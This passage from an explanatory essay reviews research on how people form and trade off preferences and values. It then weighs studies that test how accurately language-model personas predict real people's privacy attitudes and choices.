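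Some evidence supports him. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied reversals with repeated decisions and in markets, and reduced how often people reversed, as Collins and James (2015) note. List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, gave people at a sports card show one collectible and offered to swap it for another of similar value. Newcomers seldom swapped, but dealers did almost half the time, as we would expect if owning the first item made no difference.

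But people in markets may also be copying each other. Ariely and colleagues had groups bid against one another to be paid for hearing the scream. Bids within each group grew more alike over nine rounds, but groups with different starting prices did not move toward a common price. Participants earned an average of 59 cents per sound after a high starting price and 8 cents after a low one. If participants were discovering how much they disliked the sound, the two sets of groups should have converged. This is only modest evidence against Plott, because the original effect of starting prices shrank so much in the replication with sounds.

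A simpler defense is that people know what they want but report it with some error. In a random utility model, the value a person acts on is a stable part plus a random part that changes each time:

U = V + ε

She chooses option A over option B with probability

P(A) = P(V_A + ε_A > V_B + ε_B)

V is the stable value and ε (epsilon) is the error. The logit formula for accepting a location discount is one version of this, and it assumes the errors vary in a particular way.

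Random utility explains why people waver most between options they like about equally, but it doesn't easily explain the effect of adding the inferior pen. For any given set of errors, someone who prefers the elegant pen to both the cash and the inferior pen must also prefer it to the cash alone. Adding the inferior pen can therefore lower the elegant pen's share but never raise it, yet that share rose from 36% to 46%. The model can produce this rise only if V or the errors change with the menu, but then much of the preference's stability is lost.

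A newer group of economists thinks that people have preferences but find them hard to work out. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked people to value lotteries and then say how sure they were that their answer was right for them. Unsure people's valuations responded less to changes in the odds. The economists' explanation is that people who are unsure stay closer to some default answer. In a simple version,

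stated price = λ × true value + (1 − λ) × default

where λ (lambda) is closer to 1 the surer the person is. Suppose location privacy is worth $2 a month to one user and $10 to another, both have a default of $5, and λ is 0.5. They will say $3.50 and $7.50, so a gap of $8 shrinks to $4. If a number on the screen becomes the default, it will pull both prices toward itself.

*Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber, Oprea and Yang, 2024) reports more than 30 experiments on a wide range of economic decisions. In 93% of them, people who were less certain responded less to the facts that should have mattered.

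Oprea (2024) made a stronger claim in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*. He compared lotteries with "mirrors", which pay the lottery's expected value for certain but are described in the same complicated way. People misvalued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries, even though mirrors carry no risk. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues replied in 2025 that this result came largely from participants who had misunderstood the instructions. So there is stronger evidence that difficulty affects people's valuations than that it explains most of what economists had called attitudes to risk.

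### The same person, asked twice

These views make different predictions about someone who answers the same question again, or a different question about the same tradeoff:

| View | Same question again | Same tradeoff, asked another way |
|---|---|---|
| Stable preference with error | Answers vary around the same average | No shift in a particular direction |
| Discovered preference | Answers settle with practice | Differences shrink with practice |
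| Stable but hard to work out | Unsure people vary more | Answers shift, mostly among unsure people |
| Constructed preference | Similar answers if the question prompts the same reasoning | Answers shift in a predictable direction |

People's answers vary even when the question stays the same. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (Hey and Orme, 1994), people chose between the same pairs of lotteries on different days, and about a quarter of their choices changed. Random utility can explain this. If a person picks her preferred lottery 85% of the time, her choices on two independent occasions will differ about 26% of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). The retest figures that researchers use to judge digital twins reflect the same kind of variation.

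Some of the variation isn't ordinary error. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people the same question several times in a row and told them it was being repeated. Most participants still changed their answer at least once, and some paid to have a coin flip decide. They may have been hedging between options they couldn't rank. Enke and Graeber also correctly predicted that people who said they were unsure would give more variable answers when a question was repeated.

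The idea that people have stable preferences and report them with simple error explains their answers less well when the form of the question changes, because the answers then shift in a predictable direction. The student who priced the same long shot at 500, 650 and 550 points priced it above the safe bet every time, yet he chose the safe bet all three times. Repeating only one of the two questions would have made his preference look settled, because the conflict shows up only when his prices are compared with his choices.

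Collins and James explain reversals by combining the effect of the response task with random choice, and a realistic persona would need both. A simulated user with fixed weights and random error could change about a quarter of her choices when asked a second time, as Hey and Orme's participants did. But if she liked two bets about the same, random error would produce both kinds of reversal about equally often. To price the long shot higher so much more often than she chose it, she would need to give more weight to the prize when pricing bets than when choosing between them.

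## How do people decide when values they care about conflict?

Much of the evidence for constructed preferences comes from things people rarely put a price on, such as an annoying noise or the right to play a bet. People have had more practice with values such as security, freedom and kindness. In an overview of his own theory, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes values as goals that apply across situations and that each person ranks by importance. Schwartz (2022) lists ten such values. If people have a settled ranking, it might guide them when two values conflict.

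### Neighbors and opposites

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighboring values share a motive, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Security, conformity and tradition lie opposite self-direction and stimulation. Power and achievement lie opposite benevolence (concern for the people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone). Someone who leaves a steady job to travel pursues stimulation and self-direction but gives up some security.

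She may still care a good deal about security. Schwartz says people pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings, so she might buy good insurance before she goes. His circle suggests which of her values will clash, but not how much of one she would give up for another. Two people who both rank security above stimulation could need very different salaries to stay at home. Schwartz's ten values also don't include privacy or convenience.

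In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) had people set numerical tradeoffs between values. Participants reordered their own Twitter feeds with sliders for 19 values, taken from a newer version of the circle. Each slider ran from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). GPT-4o scored every post from 0 to 6 on each value, and the system ranked posts by the sum of these scores, each multiplied by its slider weight. With tradition at 1 and personal security at 0.25, one point of tradition counts as much as four points of security.

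The researchers analyzed the settings of 47 people who could move all the sliders. On average, these people's settings correlated at 0.39 with their answers to a standard values questionnaire. To test whether the settings followed the circle, the researchers multiplied the two weights in each pair of values. The product is positive when both sliders point the same way and negative when they point opposite ways. Its average correlation with the pair's distance on the circle was −0.15, which the researchers take to mean that people favored neighboring values together and set opposite values against each other.

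A correlation of that size accounts for only about 2% of the variation. The direction is also unclear, because the printed formula for distance gives neighbors a value of 1 and opposites −1, so a negative correlation would mean the reverse of what the researchers conclude. The formula may be misprinted, but the study is weak support for the circle either way.

The sliders also let people avoid choosing between values, since anyone could turn up both tradition and independent thought. But only one post can come first in a feed, so the two values could still compete. People could tell their own feed from Twitter's in 72.6% of trials when they had changed one slider, but in only 61.5% when they had changed more than one. Guessing would give 50%.

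### When people bother to weigh

The psychologist Philip Tetlock thinks people avoid weighing values against each other if they can, because it is difficult and unpleasant. His value pluralism model starts from this idea, and he used the model to explain differences in how people reason about politics (Tetlock, 1984). If one value matters much more to someone than the other, she can play down the weaker one. If both matter a lot and about equally, she can't, so she has to think about how much of each to give up.

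Tetlock scored how far people's reasoning about policy issues recognized competing considerations and connected them. The scores depended on how close together a person ranked the two values at stake, how highly they ranked them, and the combination of these two factors. Once he accounted for these, whether the person was liberal or conservative explained little more of the scores.

Someone who ranks freedom near the top and equality near the bottom may oppose a tax without ever considering what rate would be acceptable. Someone who ranks both at the top is more likely to have thought about the rate. If a researcher asks them for an acceptable rate, both will give one, but the first person may be making hers up on the spot.

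### Exchanges people refuse to consider

Some tradeoffs are offensive even to think about. The anthropologist Alan Fiske and Tetlock call these taboo tradeoffs. Their paper *Taboo Trade-offs* (1997) argues that people run some relationships by sharing, some by rank, some by taking equal turns and some by market prices, and that they object when someone applies the wrong rules. For instance, you can buy a friend a birthday present, but you shouldn't sell the one she gave you.

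People still make many of these tradeoffs without saying so. A parent who takes a better-paid job far from the family has given up time with them for money, but would probably resent being asked to put a price on that time. Fiske and Tetlock warn economists against concluding from such choices that people have compared everything on one scale.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) measured how strongly students from campus political groups objected to buying and selling various things. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 4.48 for taboo sales, such as votes, body organs and adoption rights, and 2.68 for routine ones, such as food and houses. The 12 libertarians hardly objected to the taboo sales, while socialists disliked even some of the routine ones, so which tradeoffs are taboo depends partly on the person.

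In another experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who had to decide whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In one version, the alternative was to spend the $1 million on other hospital needs. In the other, it was to save another sick boy, which Tetlock and colleagues call a tragic tradeoff because both sides are sacred. Average outrage at the director was:

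| What the director did | Decided quickly | Decided slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny instead of the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Kept the money for other needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Chose between Johnny and another boy | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Thinking for a long time made the director look better when he was choosing between two children, but worse when he was choosing between Johnny and money, even if he saved Johnny in the end.

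These are reactions to somebody else's decision, and people may be less strict about their own. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that sacred values are expressed preferences, which people's actual choices may contradict. People also often accept a taboo tradeoff once someone presents it as routine or tragic, according to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003). Participants in the traffic safety problem may have been willing to compare deaths with millions of dollars because it looked like an ordinary budget decision.

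### What a refusal does to the weights

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) call a value "protected" if people resist trading it for anything else, especially money. They think such values come from rules about actions. Someone with a protected value objects to taking part in such a trade, not just to its result.

In the utility formula, only an infinite weight on privacy would make a persona turn down every discount offered for sharing her location. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether infinite utility makes sense. If losing privacy is infinitely bad, so is a one-in-a-million chance of losing it, because a millionth of infinity is still infinity. The persona would have to give up her phone to avoid a tiny risk of a leak. She also couldn't choose between two phones, even if one was a thousand times more likely to leak, since both would be infinitely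 bad.

A rule about actions avoids this problem. If she has a rule against selling her location, she excludes that option first and then weighs the rest as usual. Another solution is to set a minimum. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* describes treating a moral obligation as a threshold, with no tradeoffs below it but some allowed above it. For example, a patient might insist that only her doctors see her records, but accept a slower website in return for stronger encryption.

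It is less clear how absolute protected values are. Baron and Leshner assume that people violate them in practice, and ask what kinds of challenge would get people to admit exceptions. Researchers also dispute whether people with protected values ignore quantities, as they would if they cared only about following a rule. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* tested this with two ways of measuring preferences, and only one reproduced the earlier evidence that people ignore quantities.

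But protected values can make people's choices more stable. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, describing environmental outcomes positively or negatively clearly affected the choices of participants with few protected values, but not those of participants with strong ones. A script that never changes may therefore be fairly realistic on subjects where a person has such a value.

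### Compromises in an imaginary war

The psychologists Fiery Cushman and Joshua Greene suggested that the thought of harming an innocent person sets off an emotional alarm that people can't weigh against other things. Most experiments couldn't test this because they allowed only two answers, such as pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others or letting the five die. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) used a dilemma with answers in between.

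Participants considered a hypothetical war that country A is certain to win against country B. Country A can fight B's army, or bomb B's civilians to make B surrender sooner. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if there is no bombing, and killing 4 million civilians will save nearly all of those soldiers. Country A can also do some of each, and every four civilians killed will save about six soldiers. Participants chose the outcome that felt morally right.

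The 1,745 participants, all American adults, each answered 21 versions with different numbers in each of two rounds. In one round, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers had been drafted, so neither group was willing. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

Most people (71%) chose a compromise at least once, and those people compromised in 58% of the cases where they could. If people couldn't weigh the two groups' lives against each other, they should have chosen only the extremes. The researchers then used a test called the generalized axiom of revealed preference to check whether each person's answers were consistent with one another.

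To see how the test works, write each outcome as (civilians spared, soldiers saved), in millions. Suppose that in the version above, someone chooses (0, 6) when she could have had (2, 3). In another version, she chooses (2, 0) when she could have had (0, 7). Saving more of one group without losing any of the other is always better, so her choices imply that

(0, 6) is at least as good as (2, 3), which is better than (2, 0)

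(2, 0) is at least as good as (0, 7), which is better than (0, 6)

Each of (0, 6) and (2, 0) would then have to be better than the other. No ranking of outcomes allows this, whatever weights she gives to soldiers and civilians. Over 21 versions, a person could produce up to 152 such contradictions. These are the results for the round in which nobody was willing, with two simulated groups for comparison:

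| Group | No contradictions | Median number |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 0 |
| Simulated: random answers | About 0% | 61 |
| Simulated: each answer copied from a random participant | About 0% | 45 |

The participants who compromised are the most informative, because someone who picks the same extreme every time can't contradict herself. The comparison with copied answers also shows that people weren't consistent merely because they all reacted to the numbers in roughly the same way.

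Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a formula to the average answers. With a little rounding, it is

rightness = √(α × civilians spared) + √((1 − α) × soldiers saved)

The weight on civilians, α, was 0.61 when nobody was willing, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. In the version with 6 million soldiers at risk, the formula peaks at about 2.0 million civilians spared when nobody was willing and 2.9 million when the soldiers had volunteered.

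The square roots produce compromises because each extra million lives saved in one group adds less than the million before. With an additive formula, like the one for privacy and convenience, every unit counts the same, so if it is right to exchange one civilian for 1.5 soldiers, it is right to exchange them all. Except in an exact tie, a persona with additive weights would always choose one extreme in this dilemma, so it could not resemble the people who compromised.

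Between rounds, 78% of participants changed at least some of their answers. Most of them still didn't contradict themselves within either round, and 69% of all participants never responded to a group becoming willing by sparing more of its members. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people build a set of weights for the situation and then discard it. So a constructed preference can still be consistent, as it was for the people who priced the annoying sounds. The change between rounds also differs from a framing effect, because having volunteered is a reason to be treated differently.

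Greene replied that his theory doesn't rule out compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that the theory still can't explain why the compromises were so consistent. They seem right about the alarm theory, but that doesn't settle how people would behave outside the experiment. The session took about 15 minutes, so nobody knows whether participants would use the same weights a month later. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* notes that real situations don't come with an explicit rate of exchange between lives. This tradeoff is also tragic rather than taboo, because both sides are lives, and the same people might have refused to trade civilians for money.

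### Neither better nor equal

The war formula gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes are either equal or one is better. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang think that sometimes neither option is better and they aren't equal either. Raz also thinks that refusing to compare can be part of a relationship. Fiske and Tetlock quote his view that it is "impoverishing" to compare the value of a marriage with a raise.

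The usual way to show that two options can be neither better, worse nor equal is the small-improvement argument. Suppose a graduate can't say that a career in law would be better for her than one in music, or the reverse. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year would make law better:

If law = music, and law + $500 > law, then law + $500 > music.

She agrees that $500 improves the law career but still doesn't think it is better than the music career. So the two careers weren't equal to begin with. Raz concludes that they are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable and "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

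Critics reply that the graduate may be uncertain. Suppose she thinks law could be anywhere from $20,000 a year worse than music to $20,000 better, with every amount in between equally likely. Adding $500 raises the chance that law is better from 50% to only about 51%, so uncertainty could explain why she stays undecided. Chang answers that uncertainty is a poor explanation when the person is the authority, as when she tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds neither better. But the research on cognitive uncertainty found that people are often unsure how much things are worth to them, so being the authority may not rule out uncertainty.

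On both views, a person may be undecided over a range of offers rather than switch at a single price. Someone might refuse $2 a month to share her location, accept $10, and find that going from $5 to $6 doesn't help her decide. The logit formula has no such range. With weights of 6 and 2, raising the discount from $3 to $3.10 raises the chance of acceptance from 50% to 55%.

### Verdicts on other people's disputes

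Lee and Goldwasser (2025), in *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, tried to estimate individuals' tradeoffs from their comments on a Reddit forum. People on the forum describe a dispute from their own lives and ask whether they behaved badly. The study covers eight of the most active commenters, who had each given between 1,782 and 2,857 verdicts.

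In Lee and Goldwasser's system, SOLAR, a language model identifies the values that conflict in a post and infers which of them the commenter favored. They grouped the values into 111 types and calculated how often each commenter chose one type over another. One commenter put respect for boundaries ahead of social expectations 90% of the time, and another did so 45% of the time. Almost all the commenters put good communication ahead of emotional influence and accountability. They differed more about personal autonomy, which one commenter put ahead of most other values but not ahead of respect for authority.

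These percentages measure how often commenters favored one value over the other, but not how much of the other value they would have given up for it. The commenters were also mostly judging different disputes, since the 18,669 verdicts cover 17,432 posts. The commenter at 90% may have seen more posts in which somebody's boundaries were badly violated. No one asked the commenters whether the model had identified their values correctly.

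A better test is whether knowing someone's past tradeoffs helps predict their next verdict. Lee and Goldwasser gave GPT-4o five of a commenter's past comments and had it predict that person's verdict on a new post. The scores below are out of 100 and weight "acceptable" and "unacceptable" verdicts equally. A post counts as controversial if less than 70% of commenters agreed about it.

| Past comments given to GPT-4o | All posts | Controversial posts |
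|---|---|---|
| Comments by random people | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| The person's own, on similar situations | 76.8 | 55.7 |
| The person's own, chosen using Schwartz's ten values | 75.8 | 55.0 |
| The person's own, on similar value conflicts | 78.1 | 60.6 |

GPT-4o did fairly well overall without knowing anything about the person, probably because most people agree about most disputes. Knowing the person's past tradeoffs helped more on controversial posts, where personal values should matter most. Even there, a much smaller model trained on each person's verdicts, with no list of values, scored 60.0. Using Schwartz's ten values worked less well than choosing comments about similar situations, perhaps because the values are too broad to describe a quarrel about a wedding.

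### A persona that always takes one side

If a script says only that a user favors privacy over convenience, and the model follows it strictly, privacy will always win, as the favored side does in the answer key of the Value Conflict Dilemma dataset. Some people do behave like this. In the war study, 367 of the 1,745 participants (21%) gave the same extreme answer to every version in both rounds. The other 79% changed their answers when the numbers or the circumstances changed.

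A person who refuses every discount offered in exchange for her location data may only have a rule against selling it, and may share her location with her sister every day. A script that says only that she favors privacy leaves out this distinction.

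## How closely do simulated privacy choices match those of real people?

Only a comparison with real people can show whether stating in a script that someone cares about privacy helps a language model predict what she will share. In published privacy surveys, people describe their general attitudes and answer questions about particular kinds of data. Researchers can give a model each person's general attitudes, have it predict the other answers, and count how often it is right.

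### A thousand people, one answer at a time

*PRIVACYSIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) did this with 200 people from each of five surveys about AI and chatbots. In one survey, Chinese adults rated how acceptable it would be for relatives, doctors, government agencies or the chatbot's provider to see what they had told a health chatbot. In another, Americans imagined living in 2049 and decided which data an assistant called MIRA could pass to various apps. The other three covered uses of people's ChatGPT histories, chatbots in group chats, and how often people tell chatbots things like their salary or religion. In total, the people sampled gave 9,400 answers to predict.

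Nine language models played these people. A prompt could include up to three kinds of information from the person's questionnaire: demographics, experience with AI, and stated privacy attitudes. The profiles describe real people, as digital twins do, but they contain roughly the information a scriptwriter would give an invented user.

A simulated answer counts as correct when

|simulated answer − real answer| ≤ 0.15 × top of the scale

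This allows an error of 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100. On a five-point scale, which runs from 0 to 4, it allows an error of 0.6, so only an exact match counts as correct. If someone says she "often" gives chatbots her phone number, a model that answers "usually" is marked wrong, just as it would be for answering "never".

By this rule, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time, compared with 20% for blind guessing on a five-point question. Most of its success didn't come from knowing the person, since it scored 36.3% with no profile. Experience and attitudes together added an average of 3.3 points across eight of the models. Larger models and more reasoning barely helped. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash scored 40.3%, and GPT-5.4 gained about half a point when it reasoned for longer.

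The small advantage of having a profile under the strict rule nearly disappears under a looser one. When Flemings and Annavaram also counted answers one step away on a five-point scale as correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.7% with the profile and 62.3% without it.

Giving everyone the most common answer to each question was right 48.8% of the time, more often than any of the models. The comparison favors this rule, because the data used to find the most common answers included the answers of the people being tested. This matters little where hundreds of people answered the same questions, as in the surveys on group chats, where the rule beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 1.0 points, and on salary and religion, where it won by 2.7. The rule won by almost 14 points on ChatGPT histories, but those scenarios varied in so many ways that few people may have seen the same one, so someone's own answer could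 easily have been the most common. Its 13-point lead on health chatbots is harder to explain this way, because 417 people shared a much smaller set of questions.

### What stated attitudes add

Here are the scores of two models with different parts of the profile:

| What the model knows about the person | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.1% | 35.9% |
| Privacy attitudes | 38.6% | 38.0% |
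| Experience with AI | 39.3% | 37.8% |
| Both | 40.3% | 39.0% |

For many of the models, a person's experience with AI predicted her privacy decisions better than her stated attitudes to privacy did, though attitudes ought to be the best guide. The differences were small, and the order was reversed for Gemma. Demographics were the least helpful predictor.

Flemings and Annavaram attribute the weakness of attitudes to the privacy paradox. Their data can't establish this, because nobody observed what these people did. The "behavior" consists of acceptability ratings, permissions for an imaginary assistant, and people's own reports of what they share. The study therefore compares general statements with specific ones, which Solove argues can differ without contradiction. In the group chat survey, the questions treated as measures of attitudes are about which messages people believe a chatbot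 can read, so they measure knowledge more than concern.

*(How) Can LLMs Enhance Privacy Research?* (2025) compared language models with human participants and found that the models' answers often showed more concern about privacy than people's did, yet the models shared more in real scenarios. A model playing a worried user could therefore show a wider gap between stated concern and choices than a worried person would.

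Flemings and Annavaram also divided the thousand people into five groups by how concerned they said they were and how much experience they had with AI. These are the average scores of four models:

| Stated concern | Experience with AI | No profile | Experience and attitudes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 33.9% | 37.3% | 3.4 |
| High | Medium | 33.9% | 42.4% | 8.5 |
| Medium | Medium | 39.9% | 41.5% | 1.6 |
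| Low | High | 35.4% | 36.5% | 1.1 |
| Low | Low | 36.0% | 39.3% | 3.3 |

Without a profile, the models did best on people in the middle. GPT-5.4's reasoning summary for one such case includes a plan to "simulate a generic person with moderate privacy attitudes". A profile helped most with people who were very concerned and had moderate experience, presumably because the model stopped treating them as average.

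People with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to simulate. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models treat heavy AI use as a sign of willingness to share, when these users may be more restrictive. A scriptwriter could easily make the same assumption about a persona who uses chatbots every day. However, the grouping is rough because the experience score gives no credit for free-text answers, so someone who described years of use in her own words could score low.

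### Crowds instead of individuals

A simulation can be better than another at predicting individuals' choices but worse at predicting the group's total. Suppose 60 of 100 people would share their location with an app. If a simulation picks 60 people at random to share, its total is perfect, but it agrees with the real individuals only about 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A simulation in which everyone shares overstates the total by 40 people but agrees with 60% of the individuals. This is how a rule that gives everyone the same answer could beat nine language models.

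*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of simulated people. Its benchmark, SP-ABCBench, has 30 tests based on 15 published studies of real people. Four tests measure attitudes, such as how worried people are about data collection. Eleven measure behavior by comparing two versions of a situation, as the gift card experiment did. The other 15 measure coherence, or whether simulated people's answers relate to one another as real people's do. For example, simulated people who are more concerned about privacy should also see more risk in disclosing data.

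The twelve models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100. Larger models again had no advantage. GPT-4.1 scored 50, while the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini scored 61. Li and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be too rational to imitate people who make privacy decisions quickly and with little attention.

An average of 50 to 64 sounds like moderate success, but its meaning depends on the scoring. For behavior, the score starts from a ratio r, the rate of some behavior in one version of the situation divided by the rate in the other. In the gift card test, r is the share of people who keep the anonymous card divided by the share who switch to it from the trackable one. When r is between 1 and 100,

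score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100)

A model that responds the same way to both versions has an r of 1 and scores 50. The median behavior score was 51.5, which corresponds to an r of only about 1.15.

The formula also doesn't include the size of the effect in people. Among the real shoppers, 52.1% kept the anonymous card and 9.7% switched to it, so r was about 5.4. A simulation that reproduced those shoppers exactly would score 68. One in which everybody kept the anonymous card and only 1% switched to it would score 100, although it would greatly exaggerate the effect. So a high behavior score shows that a simulated crowd reacts strongly in the right direction, but not that it reacts by the same amount as people. The printed ratio for the test of Brandimarte's control paradox also seems to be inverted, which would give higher scores to crowds that disclose more when they have less control.

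The attitude score also ignores how much people's answers vary. It compares the simulated average with the human average and takes off 50 points for each standard deviation between them, so a simulation in which everyone gave the average human answer would score 100. Lack of variety is a real problem in such simulations. Takahashi and Park (2026), in *Generative AI for Surveys on Payment Apps*, found that ChatGPT's simulated answers agreed with a Dutch survey, especially when grouped by privacy concern, but failed to match how much real people's answers varied.

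### Four ways to write the same person

Li and colleagues wrote their personas in four ways. Each starts from the sex, age, education and income of someone in US census data, and all but the simplest add a description of 120 to 150 words written by a language model:

| Persona | What it adds to the demographics | Attitude score | Behavior score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Nothing | not given | 56.7 |
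| Biographical | A name, job, hobbies and family | 70.9 | not given |
| General privacy stance | How the person usually handles security and privacy | 71.9 | not given |
| Written for the scenario | Traits that bear on the particular test | 54.5 | 58.6 |

One example persona is Marcus, a 34-year-old warehouse supervisor who coaches his daughter's soccer team, according to his biography. His general stance is that he values privacy but rarely thinks about online security day to day. In the scenario version, he quickly accepts app permissions when an app seems useful, even if it asks for too much data.

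The privacy policy test evaluates the last two kinds of persona. Each simulated person sees a website's sign-up page and decides whether to give real or fake information. Half see the page with a prominent link to a privacy policy, and half see it without the link. In the original study, human participants gave real information more often when the link was there.

Personas described as people with general views on privacy distrusted the page with or without the policy link, and at least 99 out of 100 gave fake information in each case. Of the personas written for the scenario, all 100 gave fake information without the link, but only 21 did with it. One said the visible policy made it comfortable using its real name.

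Real people might reason the same way, since many wrongly believe that a site with a privacy policy won't share their data. But a jump from 0 to 79 honest answers out of 100 is a very strong reaction to one link. The model also had the scenario when it wrote these personas, so it may have written the expected reaction into them. Developers can't rely on that if they don't know in advance which detail of a page will matter.

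Personas written for the scenario can also make simulations less accurate. In another test, real people disclosed more about themselves on a casual-looking quiz than on a professional-looking survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76 on this test with demographics alone and 1 with personas written for the scenario. Those personas distrusted the quiz because they didn't know who was asking, and trusted the survey because it looked official.

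Personas written for the scenario became too uniform in their attitudes. When asked how often they shred or burn personal documents, 754 of 759 gave the highest answer, compared with 461 of the personas with a general stance. Of the personas with a general stance, 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder, but only one of those written for the scenario did. A script focused on someone's caution can leave out the ordinary reasons cautious people don't always act on it.

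### Personas made from earlier decisions

*Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) presents Narriva, a method that uses a person's own past decisions in place of a general description of her attitudes. A language model reads most of a person's answers to a privacy survey and writes five short descriptions of how she decides. A smaller model then uses each description to predict those same answers. Narriva keeps the description that gives the most accurate predictions, and another model lists the mistakes in those predictions and suggests corrections for the next round. After at most three rounds, the researchers test the final description on answers the models have not seen.

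In the largest set of questions, 1,737 people in the UK rated whether a smart home assistant could share particular data with particular recipients, answering about 144 questions each. The model predicted 87% of new answers when it used descriptions based on earlier sharing answers, compared with 67% when the descriptions were based only on general attitudes.

Those attitude descriptions were based on only 16 answers, while the others were based on about 116. But quantity doesn't explain the result in another survey, about people's willingness to share fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric data. There, using 12 earlier answers about sharing gave 63% accuracy, while using 62 answers about attitudes gave only 50%.

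Fawaz and colleagues dropped neutral answers on the smart home questions and merged the rest into "acceptable" and "unacceptable", so a coin toss would be right half the time. Narriva's 87% therefore doesn't mean that it is twice as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 40.4%. Some of the questions were also easy. When the assistant offered to share thermostat history with an app for *Star Wars* quotes, 47 of 54 people found this unacceptable. The model predicted 50 of the 54 answers correctly, but predicting "unacceptable" for everyone would have been right nearly as often.

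The model was right about 41 of 58 people on sharing sleeping hours with a fitness app, a worse result than on the thermostat question. The sleep question is much closer to a tradeoff because the data has an obvious use, and some people want the health advice while others consider their sleep private. The questions also didn't put a price on the data, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how much health advice would be worth someone's sleep records.

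The model also predicted some people's answers much better than others'. One participant in a 2014 Pew Research Center survey clearly separated sensitive data, such as health records, from harmless data, such as taste in films, and the model predicted 83% of this person's answers correctly. Another avoided social media for security reasons but often searched for their own name online, and switched between a real name, pseudonyms and anonymity. The model predicted half of that person's answers correctly. Fawaz and colleagues found more generally that people with firm rules were predictable, even when the rules were unusual, while people who gave neutral or conflicting answers were not. A simulator tested mainly on people with firm rules would therefore seem more accurate than it is.

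Personas of this kind also go out of date. Fawaz and colleagues used personas based on one Pew survey to predict how a different sample would answer a later one. They scored the overlap between the simulated and real distributions of answers, with 1 as a perfect match. Personas based on reported behavior in 2019 scored 0.78 on the 2023 survey, as high as personas based on the 2023 data itself. Those based on behavior in 2014 scored 0.68, but those based on attitudes in 2014 scored 0.81, perhaps because people's values change more slowly than the apps they use.

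The method is hard to apply to new users, who have no record of earlier decisions. The surveys also covered only adults in the US and the UK, and nearly all the results come from Google's Gemini models.

### Telling the model how people decide

If models are too consistent or too rational, it might help to tell them how people make privacy decisions. All three studies tried this, using theories such as privacy calculus and bounded rationality. The first holds that people weigh the benefits of disclosure against the risks, and the second that they use mental shortcuts because their time and knowledge are limited.

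Li and colleagues added an instruction for the model to answer like a typical person who makes quick judgments about benefit, trust, effort and risk. This raised the average score of the four models they tested by 2.6 points. Behavior scores rose by 3.1 points and coherence scores by 3.4, but attitude scores fell by 1.9.

The reasoning changed much more than the scores. In one test, the simulated person has shoplifted something worth less than $20 and must decide whether to admit it in a questionnaire. The word "benefit" appeared in 13 of 100 explanations without the passage and in 61 with it, while refusals to admit the theft rose only from 79 to 90. A developer who reads only the explanations could easily think the simulation had become much more human.

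The same passage made the personas' stated attitudes less like those of real people. One persona, a technology worker, first said it was extremely motivated to take every step to protect its accounts, rating itself 5 out of 5. After reading the passage about tradeoffs, it chose 3 and said it balanced security with convenience. Real people tend to give the more idealistic answer on such questionnaires. Li and colleagues conclude that the passage made the personas' reasoning closer to how people act than to how they say they would act.

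Flemings and Annavaram found no such benefit. When the profile included experience and attitudes, Gemini 3 Flash scored 40.3% under the ordinary prompt and between 40.0% and 40.3% with each of three theories. Gemma 4 31B did slightly worse with each theory than with the ordinary prompt.

Part of the explanation is that Flemings and Annavaram score individuals, while Li and colleagues score populations. A prompt can make a simulated population respond to a policy link without helping the model predict which individuals would respond. But Fawaz and colleagues measured both and found that organizing their personas around a theory made no difference to either on average, so the difference in scoring can't be the whole explanation.

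Differences between the tests probably matter too. Li and colleagues compare reactions to two versions of a situation, and their added passage includes the sentence "If a request feels clear, familiar, and low-effort, it's normal to go along." This points the model to the kind of detail that differs between the versions. The other two studies mostly ask for an answer to one situation at a time. The gain in behavior scores is also modest, about what a simulation would get if its ratio rose from 1.5 to 2. That rise would raise the score whether or not people react so strongly.

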